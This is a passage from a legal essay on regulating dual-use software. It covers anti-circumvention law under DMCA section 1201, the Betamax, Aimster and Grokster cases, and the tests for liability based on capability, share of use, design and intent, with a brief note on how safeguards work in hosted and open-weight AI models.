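# Regulating general-purpose software by its potential misuse: lessons from anti-circumvention law

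## The regulatory choice and how section 1201 works

Dual-use software has lawful uses, but people can also use it to cause harm or break the law. Examples include programs that copy film discs and artificial intelligence (AI) models that write code or generate pictures. American copyright law has dealt with such products for more than forty years, first video recorders and later software. Since 1998, much of the debate has been about anti-circumvention law, the rules against breaking the digital locks on copyrighted films, music, books and programs. The main statute is section 1201 of Title 17 of the United States Code, which Congress enacted as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

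A lawmaker worried about a dual-use tool has roughly three options. The law can punish people who misuse the tool, restrict the tool itself, or hold the supplier responsible for what users do with it.

Punishing misuse leaves lawful users alone, but it is difficult to enforce, especially when the wrongdoers are numerous and hard to identify. In a March 2026 opinion on online music copying, reproduced by FindLaw, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that "pursuing each individual infringer does little to stem the tide". Restricting the tool is easier to enforce because suppliers are usually fewer and easier to find than users, but it also takes the tool away from everyone with a lawful use for it. The Court identified another drawback in 1984, reasoning from patent law that a rights holder who can sue over the mere sale of a device gains effective control over that device's market, including sales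 to people who never infringe.

Supplier liability falls between the two. It doesn't ban any product, but a company that must pay for its customers' conduct may withdraw the product or severely limit its features, so a harsh enough liability rule works much like a ban. Whether such a rule is fair depends largely on what the supplier can see and control. The seller of a boxed program normally has no contact with it after the sale, while a company that runs an online service can watch for abuse and close accounts.

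US copyright law uses all three approaches. Ordinary infringement law makes users liable for unlawful copying, court-made doctrines of secondary liability make some suppliers liable, and section 1201 bans certain tools outright.

### Four tests for a tool

A law that applies to tools or their suppliers, and not only to people who misuse the tools, needs a test for which tools or suppliers it covers. Four tests recur in the cases and statutes, and they can lead to different results for the same piece of software.

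Imagine a program that decrypts a film DVD and saves the film as an ordinary video file. A thousand people buy it. Eight hundred infringe copyright by copying rented films to keep. The other two hundred are teachers who cut short clips for their classes. Assume their clips are lawful under fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works for purposes such as teaching and criticism.

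Under the capability test, a court looks at what the tool can do. The classic form comes from the 1984 ruling on Sony's Betamax video recorder, in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses" for its sale to escape contributory liability, meaning liability for helping others to infringe. The disc-copying program very probably passes because it has customers who use it to make teaching clips, but this is not certain because the Court declined to say how much lawful use is enough. The test suits developers because they can apply it before they sell any copies. It also permits almost any general-purpose software, even if most buyers misuse it.

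Under the share-of-use test, a court instead considers what proportion of actual use is harmful. Here it is 80 percent, so the program fails if the law draws the line at half. If it were 20 percent, the same code would pass. A supplier therefore can't know at release whether a program will pass, and the result may change as its customers change. The proportion also doesn't measure severity, and a tool with one harmful use in a thousand might still do enormous damage. The Betamax opinion does mention actual use. The sentence before the capability rule protects equipment "widely used for legitimate, unobjectionable purposes", but the Court then made clear that a product can qualify without being widely used that way.

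A court applying the design test examines what the maker primarily built the tool to do, or whether the tool has more than limited purposes besides circumvention. The result depends heavily on how the court describes the purpose. The teachers count in the program's favor if the purpose is "copying films", but not if it is "decrypting DVDs", because a teacher decrypts the disc just as a pirate does. A disc copier that works only on unencrypted discs would pass the test under either description.

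Under the intent test, liability depends on the supplier's purpose rather than on the software itself. Copyright law calls this inducement. The Supreme Court's 2005 statement of the rule, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Secondary Liability and TPMs (Week 11)*, covers anyone who supplies a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The proof must come from what the supplier said or from other active steps to encourage infringement. A seller who advertises a program with the line "rent it once, keep it forever" is at serious risk of liability. If the same code is sold with a manual about making classroom clips, the seller is probably safe, even if he suspects that most of his customers use it to infringe, because knowledge alone does not amount to intent. The March 2026 opinion in FindLaw confirms this for services, and limits contributory liability to suppliers who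 induce infringement or whose service has no substantial lawful use. The test does not reach a supplier who profits from misuse but says nothing incriminating.

### What section 1201 bans

Section 1201 separately bans the act of circumvention and tools for it. Subsection (a)(1) prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*). Congress delayed this ban for two years after enactment, so it took effect in 2000.

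Circumvention means decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing a technological measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if its ordinary operation requires some information, process or treatment, applied with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. The definition sets no minimum strength for the measure, despite the word "effectively". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026), a guide for the public, gives two examples of forbidden acts: decrypting a Blu-ray disc to watch it on an unauthorized device, and bypassing the password protection on a music streaming service.

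Subsections (a)(2) and (b) forbid making, importing, offering to the public, providing or otherwise trafficking in circumvention tools. These bans cover services, components and parts as well as finished products. On that wording, a supplier gains little by including a decryption module in a large suite of innocent video-editing functions.

Subsection (a)(2) covers tools that defeat access controls, which keep users from opening a work without permission. Subsection (b) covers tools that defeat copy controls, which let a user open a work but prevent the user from copying it or exercising another of the copyright owner's rights. Congress banned the act of circumvention only for access controls. Someone who breaks a pure copy control does not violate section 1201 by doing so, although the copying that follows may be infringement. In practice, the distinction often protects users less than it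 seems to, because one measure can control both access and copying. The U.S. Copyright Office cites the protection on DVDs as an example.

A tool falls under either ban if it meets any one of three grounds:

- Its maker designed or produced it primarily to circumvent.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention.
- The supplier markets it for circumvention, or someone acting in concert with the supplier does so with the supplier's knowledge.

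The first ground is a design test. The second is mostly a design test too, though the words "or use" give a court reason to look at what customers do with the product, and "commercially significant" may mean that lawful uses with no market value get little weight. The third resembles the intent test. Because any one ground is enough for liability, a supplier has to avoid all three, and it can still be liable for how it advertises a product designed for lawful uses.

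Each of the grounds differs from the capability test. Under the Betamax rule, a court considers whether a product has substantial uses that do not *infringe*, whereas under section 1201 it considers whether the product has purposes other than to *circumvent*. If all thousand buyers of the disc-copying program were teachers making lawful clips, every one of them would still be using it to decrypt a DVD without the studio's authority. The program would easily pass the Betamax test but would still meet the first ground, and very likely the second.

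Subsection (c) provides that nothing in section 1201 enlarges or diminishes contributory liability for infringement, so a supplier can win an infringement suit under the capability test and still lose a section 1201 suit over the same product. Under the same subsection, makers of ordinary electronics and computers do not have to design their products to respond to any particular lock, as long as the products do not otherwise fall within the tool bans.

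Congress did impose such a duty for one kind of machine. Subsection (k) required new VHS recorders to conform to a technology called automatic gain control, starting eighteen months after enactment, so that a recorder would either not record a protected film or record a visibly degraded picture. The subsection also restricted copyright owners, who could use the technology against copying of pay-per-view programs and prerecorded cassettes, for instance, but not against home taping of ordinary free broadcasts. This is a different way to regulate a dual-use product. The machine stays on sale with a compulsory safeguard, and the law specifies a lawful use that the safeguard may not block.

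### The permanent exceptions

Subsections (d) to (j) contain seven permanent exceptions, most of them narrow.

- Nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions may break an access control solely to decide whether to acquire a work, if no identical copy is reasonably available in another form.
- Government officers and contractors may carry out lawfully authorized investigative, protective, intelligence and information security work.
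- A lawful user of a computer program may circumvent to find out what another, independently written program needs in order to work with it, and may build and share tools solely for that purpose.
- Encryption researchers may break the protection on a lawfully obtained copy where the research requires it, after a good faith effort to get permission, and may give their tools to collaborators.
- A court that applies subsection (a) to a component may consider whether a product needs that component, where the product's sole purpose is to keep minors away from material on the internet.
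- A user may disable a function that collects personal information about online activity without conspicuous notice and without a way to refuse.
- Security testers may circumvent with the authorization of the owner or operator of the computer system, and may make and distribute tools solely for such testing.

Some of these permissions allow circumvention but leave the tool bans in place. The library exception expressly gives no right to make or supply tools, and the privacy exception lifts only the ban on circumvention itself. A person may therefore switch off hidden tracking, but under the statute's text nobody may sell them a program designed for that purpose. The temporary exemptions that the Librarian of Congress grants every three years have the same limit. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, only Congress can create new exemptions from the tool bans.

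### Why lawful use does not excuse breaking the lock

Section 1201 separates lawful access to a film from lawful use of it, though people often assume that a right to use the film includes a right to get at it. Copyright infringement means doing something reserved to the copyright owner, such as copying, without permission or a legal excuse such as fair use. A user violates subsection (a)(1) by bypassing an access control, whether or not any copying follows. In *Unbalanced Interests*, a critical study of the exemption procedure, Weinberg calls circumvention a "stand-alone violation" and gives the example of a bootlegger who sells copies of a DVD. The bootlegger is liable once for the copies and again for breaking the lock. A teacher who breaks the lock to make a lawful clip is not liable for the copying but, without an exemption, could still be liable for the circumvention.

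Subsection (c)(1) preserves defenses "to copyright infringement", including fair use, but these are not defenses to a claim for circumvention. Weinberg notes that Congress chose not to write a general fair use exemption and relied instead on the permanent list of exemptions and the periodic rulemaking. Open Casebook's *Secondary Liability; DMCA* gives the example of a researcher who wants to run statistical analysis over thousands of e-books. The analysis may be fair use, but the researcher still needs separate permission to remove the encryption.

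The practical case for so strict a rule is that a decrypted file is equally easy to pass on whether a teacher or a pirate made it. Congress also wanted copyright owners to feel safe enough to release their works in digital form. But the rule burdens people who were never going to infringe. Temporary exemptions relieve part of that burden, and the final rule in the Federal Register (2024) renews one for educational use of short film clips. That exemption permits the teacher to decrypt the disc but does not permit anyone to supply her with the software.

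### Penalties

Anyone injured by a violation may sue in federal court. The judge can issue an injunction, impound devices and, in a final judgment, order them modified or destroyed. But the statute forbids any prior restraint on constitutionally protected speech or press.

A successful claimant can recover actual damages plus the violator's profits, or can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer or performance of a service. For suppliers, how a court counts violations matters more than the amount for each one. If a court treated each of the thousand copies of the disc-copying program as a separate product, the seller would owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million without the studios having to prove any loss. The court may triple the award for a repeat violation within three years of a judgment. It may reduce or waive the award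 for a violator who proves that they had no reason to know the conduct was unlawful, and it must waive damages for a nonprofit library, archive, educational institution or public broadcaster that proves the same.

Criminal liability requires a willful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offense carries a fine of up to $500,000, up to five years in prison, or both, and the maximums double for later offenses. Nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions are exempt from the criminal provisions, as are public broadcasters. A hobbyist who gives away a decryption program may well fall outside those provisions too, but can still be sued.

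### AI models and their safeguards

A current AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on data. With a hosted model, the file stays on the provider's servers. Users send requests and receive answers, and the provider can keep records, block requests or cut a user off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it. The developer does not see what happens to those copies and cannot recall them. Safeguards are measures developers take against harmful use, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or screening requests and answers with a separate filter. A person who runs an open-weight model on a private machine can leave out the filter. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning, which is further training on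 new data, can weaken or remove them. People also use fine-tuning, often with the same software, to teach a model the vocabulary of a medical specialty or a language it handles badly.

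## The Betamax video recorder

The capability test comes from a lawsuit over Sony's Betamax, a machine that taped television programs. It had its own tuner, so it could record one channel while the owner watched another, and a timer, so it could record while nobody was home. In the late 1970s it cost roughly $875 to $1,000, and a three-hour cassette cost about $21. Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued in November 1976. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Betamax Case* points out that Universal's parent company, MCA, was then preparing a rival videodisc system. The studios may therefore have had a commercial motive besides copyright.

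The studios' real targets were Sony, its American distributor, four retailers and an advertising agency, not the people who taped programs. They did name one Betamax owner, William Griffiths, as a defendant, but he was a client of their own law firm, had consented to the role and faced no claim for damages. The studios wanted damages, a share of the profits and an order to stop making and selling the machine. The trial judge's opinion, *Universal City Studios v. Sony Corp. of Amer* (Ferguson, 1979), also lists a fallback demand that Sony modify the Betamax so that it could not record copyrighted programs. Ferguson doubted that this would work, because a jamming system would need the cooperation of broadcasters and producers, and if Sony removed the tuner, buyers could purchase one separately.

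Ferguson ruled for Sony after a five-week trial. The federal appeals court for the western states reversed his ruling in 1981. Writing for the court in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Sony Corporation of America* (1981), Kilkenny judged the recorder by its primary purpose, which was to copy television programs, virtually all of them under copyright. The Supreme Court heard the case twice and reversed the appeals court in January 1984, by five votes to four. Stevens (1984) wrote the majority opinion in *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*

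### What owners did with it

The studios and Sony each commissioned a telephone survey in the summer of 1978. The studios' pollsters interviewed 805 people and Sony's interviewed 998. The main use in both surveys was time-shifting, which means recording a program, watching it once at a more convenient time and then erasing it. In the studios' survey, 75.4 percent of owners used the machine for time-shifting at least half the time. In Sony's survey, 96 percent of owners had used it to record something they would otherwise have missed. Of the programs they had played in the previous month, 70.4 percent had been watched only once.

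But many owners also kept tapes. Owners had an average of about 32 cassettes in the studios' survey and 25 in Sony's. The studios feared that people with tape libraries would stop watching reruns and going to the cinema. Sony's respondents mostly reported no change: 81.9 percent watched as much ordinary television as before or more, and 83.2 percent said the machine had not affected how often they went to the movies. These respondents were early buyers of an expensive machine, so their answers are weak evidence about what millions of later owners would do. The studios, however, conceded that the Betamax had cost them no measurable revenue so far, and their experts could not say when, or at what level of sales, the losses would begin.

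### Broadcasters who welcomed taping

Sony also called witnesses who did not object to home recording, including representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey, and the head of the National Religious Broadcasters. Channel 58, an educational station in Los Angeles, published a guide telling viewers which programs they could tape. Of the 107 programs in the spring 1978 edition, 62 could be taped at home to some extent and 21 without restriction. Fred Rogers, whose children's program *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood* reached more than three million families a day, testified that recording it was a real service to families who could not watch at the scheduled hour.

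This evidence mattered because Universal and Disney together owned well under 10 percent of television programming. A ban on the recorder would also have affected the owners of the rest, some of whom wanted the larger audience that taping gave them. Stevens concluded that a copyright owner who sues an equipment seller must either ask for relief that affects only its own programs or speak for virtually all the copyright holders with an interest in the outcome, and the two studios could do neither.

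The Court also held that time-shifting was fair use even when the copyright owner objected. Viewers could already watch the whole program for free, the copying was private and noncommercial, and the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them. The Betamax therefore had two lawful uses, taping with permission and time-shifting without it. The Court did not need to decide whether keeping a library of films was also lawful.

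### The staple-article rule

The Copyright Act had no provision on when a seller is liable for its customers' infringement, so the majority borrowed a rule from patent law. The Patent Act makes a person liable for knowingly selling a component specially made to infringe a patent. It exempts any "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use", meaning an ordinary product with worthwhile uses that don't infringe.

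Older patent cases concerned goods such as ink for a patented printing machine and dry ice for a patented refrigeration system. If the owner of the printing patent could sue anyone who sold suitable ink, the patent would in effect cover ink too, and printers with no connection to the invention would have to buy ink on the patent owner's terms. Stevens saw the same danger in the studios' claim. The studios held copyrights in certain films and programs, but a win would have given them control over a recorder that they had not invented and that people also used to tape hockey games.

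The majority asked what the product was *capable* of because blocking the sale of a machine takes away all its lawful uses, and the copyright owner has no claim to any of them. This is true even if lawful uses are a small part of the total, and however many users infringe. The majority therefore required only that the lawful uses be substantial.

Sony also benefited because its only contact with Betamax owners was at the moment of sale. Courts had earlier held dance-hall owners and concert managers responsible for unlicensed music, but those defendants dealt with the performers at the time of the infringement and could have stepped in.

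### The dissent's alternative

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, accepted that the law should not punish companies for selling typewriters and cameras, but he would have considered how a product is actually used. Under his rule, a seller is not liable if a significant portion of the product's use is non-infringing. The seller may be liable if virtually all of the use is infringing, or if nobody would buy the product for its lawful uses alone, because it is then knowingly profiting from infringement.

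Blackmun left open whether Sony would lose under this rule. Ferguson had declined to find what percentage of home recording was legal, and Blackmun wanted to send the case back for an answer. The appeals court had considered how much television was under copyright, but Blackmun thought it should have considered how much of the taping was infringing.

The trial figures give a rough idea of how the count might have gone. In Sony's survey, sports made up 7.3 percent of Betamax use, and entertainment shows were more than 80 percent of the programs recorded. If the survey counted sports separately from entertainment, at most 13 percent of recordings were news, education, religion and everything else.

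If time-shifting is fair use, most of the 100 recordings are lawful and Sony wins under either test, as Blackmun acknowledged. If, as he believed, taping without permission is infringement, Sony very probably still wins under the capability test, because millions of people could tape sports, religious and educational programs with the owners' permission. Under the share-of-use test, the answer is uncertain. If only the seven sports recordings had permission, 93 percent of the use is infringing, and a court could fairly call that "virtually all". If the 13 others also had permission, the infringing share falls to about 80 percent, and the remaining fifth might count as a significant portion. Blackmun set no threshold. He doubted that even the seven had permission, because the majority had not established that the leagues owned the copyrights in their broadcasts, and he noted that there was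 no evidence that anyone taped *Mister Rogers*.

His main complaint about the capability test was that almost any copying device would pass it. He wrote that "only the most unimaginative manufacturer" of such a device would fail to come up with a substantial lawful use. He was largely right, since a general-purpose copier can always copy something that is out of copyright or that its owner is happy to share. Supporters of the test have to argue that its benefits justify protecting so many devices.

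The justices also disagreed about who should bear the risk while a technology's effects are still unknown. The majority required the studios to show that meaningful harm was likely. Blackmun thought a reasonable possibility of harm should be enough when the copying adds nothing new for the public, since proof may be impossible while the technology is young. Unlike the majority, he also counted the revenue the studios lost from people who bought recorders to watch programs at other times. Those people would probably have paid the studios something for the same convenience, but that money was going to Sony.

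### Why the capability test favors new tools

Some lawful uses can only develop once a product is on sale. Channel 58 had no reason to print taping permissions in its program guide before its viewers owned recorders. Similarly, Stevens remarked in a footnote that people who watch live television would not buy prerecorded tapes without a machine to play them on. The market for prerecorded films was just starting at the time of the trial. Universal was selling *Animal House* and *The Sting* on disc for $15.95 each, and Twentieth Century-Fox had released fifty titles for home recorders. A court that measured the share of lawful use in a product's first years would miss uses like these, while the capability test lets a supplier rely on potential uses. The majority itself counted the "significant potential for future authorized copying" in Sony's favor.

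The capability test also lets a supplier know its legal position before launch. Under a share-of-use test, the supplier would have to predict the law as well as its customers' behavior. Between 1979 and 1984, one court held that home taping was lawful, a second that it was infringement, and a third that at least time-shifting was lawful. Under a share-of-use test, the Betamax could have gone from legal to illegal and back without any change in the machine or in how people used it. Ferguson similarly thought that commerce would suffer if manufacturers of staple goods were liable whenever they could guess that some buyers would do something a court later found to be infringing.

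The test provides only limited certainty. Sony spent more than seven years in litigation before it got an answer, and the word "substantial" leaves room for argument about products with few lawful uses. Later rulings have also narrowed and restated the test. A lawful use that appears after release can protect the seller from liability, but a harmful use that appears after release does not make the seller liable. This is sensible if the harm is modest or can be put right afterwards, but much harder to accept if the first serious misuse could be a disaster.

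### What happened to home video

The Betamax stayed on sale throughout the case. It then lost the market to VHS, a rival cassette format, and Sony began making VHS machines in 1988. Video recorders in general still did very well, and so did the studios. By the late 1980s Americans were spending more on renting and buying videocassettes than on cinema tickets.

People often cite this story as proof that the majority was right, and it partly supports that claim. The studios tried to stop the sale of a machine that later made them a great deal of money, which is a good reason to be skeptical when an industry predicts its own ruin. But most of that money came from prerecorded tapes, which a machine can play without a tuner, and the studios had told the Court that they did not object to recorders without tuners. So they might have won the case and still had a large video business, perhaps with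 a royalty on every recorder as well. However, Kilkenny thought consumers wanted the product because it could tape off the air. If he was right, far fewer homes would have had a machine to play rented films if the studios had won, though there is no way to check this.

Many other companies were already selling recorders in early 1978, according to *Copyright gone with the betamax*, a law-review note from the late 1970s, so the ruling did not create the market. It removed a legal threat from an industry that was growing anyway. It is also only one case, and the product's opponents admitted that it had not yet cost them anything, so it offers little guidance on tools that do serious damage.

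### The problem of remedies

If the seller is not liable, a copyright owner has to pursue the users. For home taping, that would have meant searching people's homes, so the right had little practical value. At trial the studios proved only 32 individual recordings of their works. In 1971, when Congress was considering audio taping, Barbara Ringer, a senior official at the Copyright Office, told it, "I do not see anybody going into anyone's home" to prevent the practice.

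Blackmun argued that the majority had created this problem by confusing whether Sony was liable with what a court should order. A court could hold Sony liable and still let it sell the Betamax, while awarding the copyright owners damages or a continuing royalty. Austria and West Germany already charged royalties on recording equipment. Sony might also have been able to build a recorder that let broadcasters block the taping of particular programs.

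The majority replied that a royalty would still treat the recorder as the studios' property, with the studios renting out their control over it instead of refusing to share it. In practice, a court-ordered royalty on each machine would also have made a hockey fan pay two studios whose programs he might never tape, and the judge would have had to decide what to do about the copyright owners who were not in the case. Blackmun conceded that such relief might require bringing those owners in. The countries he cited usually relied on collecting societies, which gather payments on behalf of many authors.

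These are good reasons for a court to hesitate before inventing a levy, but they don't show that a levy is a bad idea. The majority's position also depended heavily on the absence of proven losses. If the studios had shown that taping was costing them a lot of money, leaving them with nothing would have been much harder to justify.

The majority answered that Congress could act if it wanted to, and it still can. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) lists ways Congress could define supplier liability by statute. The 1998 copy-control requirement for VHS recorders, in section 1201(k), came close to Blackmun's blocking idea, but its exception for free broadcasts still allowed the home taping that Universal and Disney had sued over.

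## File-sharing software and internet access

Two facts helped Sony in the Betamax case. Most owners used the recorder for time-shifting, which the Court held to be lawful, and Sony had no contact with them after the sale. The music-sharing services that appeared around 2000 usually lacked at least one of these advantages. Napster, the best known, kept a central index of the song files on its users' computers, and users copied songs directly from one another. The record companies presented evidence that 87 percent of the files available on Napster were copyrighted. In 2001 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the companies would probably win, partly because Napster could have used its index to find and block infringing songs. Napster could not comply with the resulting court order and had to shut down (Ochoa, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright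 Law*, 2026).

### Aimster and the cost of prevention

Aimster, a service run by John Deep, let people swap files through instant-messaging services such as AOL's. Its server searched the computers of online users for a requested song and started the transfer. The software encrypted everything users sent each other, so Deep could say he didn't know what they were copying. A trial judge's preliminary injunction put Aimster out of business, and Deep appealed to the federal appeals court in Chicago.

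Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, upheld the injunction but rejected the main arguments of both sides. The record companies claimed that the Betamax rule covered only products, and that a service provider is liable once it knows that customers are infringing. Posner replied that this could endanger AOL's own messaging service, since some of its customers were certainly sending each other copyrighted files. Deep claimed that he needed to show only that people *could* use Aimster lawfully. Posner thought this would protect a seller even if nobody ever used the product lawfully. He drew an analogy to prostitution, in which a shopkeeper who sells dresses to women he knows are prostitutes is not an accomplice, but the owner of a massage parlor is one if the staff could give massages but in fact sell only sex.

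Posner therefore wanted "some estimate of the respective magnitudes" of lawful and infringing use. Future uses could count only if they were reasonably probable. He listed five lawful or arguably lawful ways people might use Aimster, such as trading songs by new bands that had given permission, or sending each other dirty jokes in private. But Deep had no evidence that anyone had ever used the service lawfully. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples, and its only income came from a club that charged $4.95 a month for one-click downloads of the forty songs most popular with members.

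Under Posner's approach, even if a service has real lawful uses, a provider whose service also has substantial infringing uses must show that it would have been "disproportionately costly" to eliminate or at least substantially reduce them. For example, a messaging service might carry ten million files a month, two million of them pirated songs. The provider would probably be liable if it could stop most of the piracy with song-matching software that costs $100,000 a year and chose not to use it, but probably not if the only effective method were to pay staff to read everyone's private messages.

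Posner applied the same reasoning to encryption. He accepted that encryption protects privacy and that selling it is not suspicious in itself. However, Deep had not shown that hiding the transfers from Aimster itself added important value to the service or saved much money. Posner called this concealment willful blindness, which the law treats as knowledge.

This test resembles ordinary negligence law, in which a court considers whether a precaution was worth its cost. It is sensible for a company that could easily prevent harm and chooses not to. But it gives developers much less certainty than the capability test, because they have to predict what a judge will later think of a filter they did not build. It also goes further than the Betamax decision. Posner pointed out that Sony could have left out the fast-forward button, which people used to skip commercials, and that the majority never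 discussed such changes. Because Deep had no evidence of lawful use, Posner could have decided the case without the cost test, so the opinion doesn't show how the test would work in a difficult case.

### Grokster and the evidence of intent

Grokster and StreamCast gave up even more control than Aimster. Their free programs connected users' computers to each other, and no company server handled the searches or transfers, so neither company knew which files people were copying. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software. According to the Supreme Court's opinions, a statistician hired by the film and music companies found that nearly 90 percent of the files available on Grokster's network were copyrighted works. Grokster and StreamCast disputed that figure, which measured available files rather than downloads, but they conceded that most downloads were infringing.

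The lower courts ruled for Grokster and StreamCast because the software had lawful uses and the companies did not know about specific infringements while they could still stop them. In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice David Souter explained that the Betamax rule prevents courts from presuming bad intent merely because a company designed or sold a dual-use product, but lets them consider other evidence of intent.

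Other evidence included an internal email in which a StreamCast executive wrote that the company would be ready to capture Napster's 32 million users when Napster closed. A draft StreamCast advertisement asked, "When the lights went off at Napster ... where did the users go?" StreamCast's chief technology officer said that the goal was to "get in trouble with the law and get sued", because this would put the company in the news. Grokster inserted codes in its website so that people who searched for "Napster" would find it, and sent users a newsletter promoting its access to popular copyrighted songs. Both companies helped users who wrote in with questions about playing copyrighted films.

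Souter also noted that neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and that both sold advertising, so they earned more as people used the software more. But he said the advertising model would not prove intent by itself. And in a footnote he wrote that, where a product has substantial lawful uses, a court could not hold its supplier liable just for doing nothing to stop infringement. A missing filter can therefore only strengthen other evidence of intent. This is hard to reconcile with Posner's cost test, under which a provider with lawful users could be liable just because it did not take an affordable precaution.

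The Court sent the case back without a final ruling on either company's liability. Grokster closed later that year. In 2010 a federal judge in New York held that the company behind LimeWire, another file-sharing program, had induced infringement, and issued a permanent injunction to shut the program down.

The intent test worked well against suppliers who had written down their plans, but it is much weaker against careful ones. Souter counted StreamCast's draft advertisements as evidence of intent even though nothing showed that the company had published them, so harmless public marketing is not a complete defense. But a careful company can also avoid revealing its intent in internal emails. Copyright owners reasonably see this as a loophole, while developers benefit because their liability depends on their own behavior rather than on what millions of strangers do with the software.

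### Is ten percent lawful use enough?

The Court did not decide whether Grokster would have avoided liability without the incriminating evidence. Six justices addressed that question in two separate opinions and split three to three.

Justice Stephen Breyer thought that Grokster passed the capability test. He calculated that only about 9 percent of Betamax recordings had been of programs whose owners were known not to object. On Grokster's network, about 10 percent of the files appeared to be non-infringing, including free songs by bands such as Wilco and out-of-copyright books. He reasoned that if 9 percent had been substantial in 1984, 10 percent should be too. He admitted that 10 percent might be too little if it never grew, but he expected people to share more lawful material, such as research data, podcasts and old news broadcasts.

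Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the evidence was too thin to decide the point for Grokster without a trial. The statistician had lacked the information to classify the last 10 percent of files, so he had not found that they were lawful. People also used Grokster overwhelmingly to infringe, whereas the Betamax's main use was lawful. Ginsburg also examined statements from the companies' witnesses, including Richard Prelinger, a film archivist. He had declared that he welcomed the sharing of his films through programs like Grokster, but when lawyers questioned him he said, "I have no understanding of Grokster." Ginsburg did not think a large number of lawful copies was enough, since users of the two networks shared billions of files a month and even 1 percent would be tens of millions.

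Ginsburg was right about the evidence, since Breyer's 10 percent consisted of files that nobody had identified. Breyer's argument about predictability was stronger. Under Ginsburg's approach, a start-up might have to prove in court that lawful uses were likely to develop, and a company with a new product rarely has much proof. If it guessed wrong, it could owe between $750 and $30,000 for every work infringed. Breyer also doubted that judges could settle the technical disputes a stricter rule would raise. The studios said Grokster could easily add a filter, but several computer science professors disagreed.

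Stevens and O'Connor, who had been in the Betamax majority, joined Breyer, while Rehnquist, who had dissented in 1984, joined Ginsburg. The justices still disagreed about whether to count actual use, a question the Betamax rule was supposed to have settled.

Breyer added that copyright owners could still sue users. The record industry had filed thousands of such suits since September 2003, and in the following year the estimated number of Americans downloading files fell from about 35 million to 23 million, though some people surveyed may have just become less willing to admit to it. Lawful services were also improving. The share of downloaders who had used a paid service rose from 24 percent to 43 percent in a year, which suggests that a good lawful alternative may reduce misuse without restricting the software.

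### Evidence on innovation

Breyer's argument depends on the claim that legal risk discourages useful new products. Two later studies tried to find out whether it does.

Law professor Michael Carrier interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice presidents from technology companies, record labels and venture capital firms for *Copyright and Innovation* (2012). Interviewees said funding for digital music start-ups dried up after the Napster ruling. They also said the record labels' lawsuits, some of them against investors and executives personally, scared people away from the field.

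These interviews are good evidence of how copyright suits can affect investors' decisions, but they cannot show how much innovation was lost. Carrier's sample was not random, and his interviewees were recalling events from about a decade earlier, in which many of them had a stake. The dot-com crash happened at almost the same time as the Napster case and would have hurt music start-ups anyway. Some of the companies that never formed might also have enabled infringement as Napster did, and copyright owners would not count their absence as a loss.

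In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that the cable company Cablevision could offer a video recorder that stored customers' programs on the company's servers. The court held that the customer, not Cablevision, made the copies. Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, reasoned that this reduced the legal risk for cloud computing, which also involves storing customers' files remotely. In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011), he compared the change in investment in American cloud companies after the ruling with the change in Europe, where the ruling had no legal force. If American investment rose by 50 percent and European investment by 20 percent, for example, he would attribute the extra 30 percentage points to the ruling.

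Lerner estimated that the decision led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of additional investment in American cloud companies over two and a half years. The method removes trends that affected the United States and Europe equally, but not other changes that favored the United States. This is a serious problem because the worst of the financial crisis began within weeks of the ruling, and American and European investors may have recovered at different speeds. In addition, many cloud companies sell business software, so television studios are unlikely to sue them.

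Cablevision won on the question of who made the copies, so Lerner's study concerns direct infringement, not a supplier's liability for its customers' infringement. It also measured only investment, not what the ruling cost copyright owners. Together, the two studies make it quite likely that copyright rulings affect where investors put their money, but they do not show that the Betamax rule strikes the right balance.

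### Picker's argument about continuing control

Randal Picker, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought the Betamax rule depended too heavily on the technology of its time. Sony had to design the recorder before it knew how people would use it, and could not change the machines once they were in people's homes. Much modern software stays connected to its maker and receives updates. In *Rewinding Sony* (2005), Picker argued that a supplier with this kind of control should have a continuing duty to redesign its product as misuse becomes clear.

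Suppose a company sells a video recorder that downloads new software every night. At launch, nobody knows whether customers will mostly record programs to watch later or send copies of films to strangers. A year later, the company learns that a sharing feature is used almost entirely for piracy. Under the capability test, the recorder's lawful uses protect the company even if it does nothing about the piracy. Under Picker's approach, the company might have to change the sharing feature to reduce piracy, but customers could still record programs to watch later.

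Picker's argument weakens one of the best reasons for the capability test, that stopping the sale of a product also takes away its lawful uses. An update can sometimes remove only the harmful use. But a duty that depends on control gives suppliers a reason to avoid having control. Grokster and StreamCast were harder to hold liable because they ran no central index like the one Napster could have used to block songs. A lawmaker who adopted Picker's rule would also need a rule for companies that give up control on purpose, like the one Posner applied to Deep's encryption. Keeping control also often requires ongoing surveillance, because a company can't respond to misuse it doesn't see.

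### Cox and the limits of supplier liability

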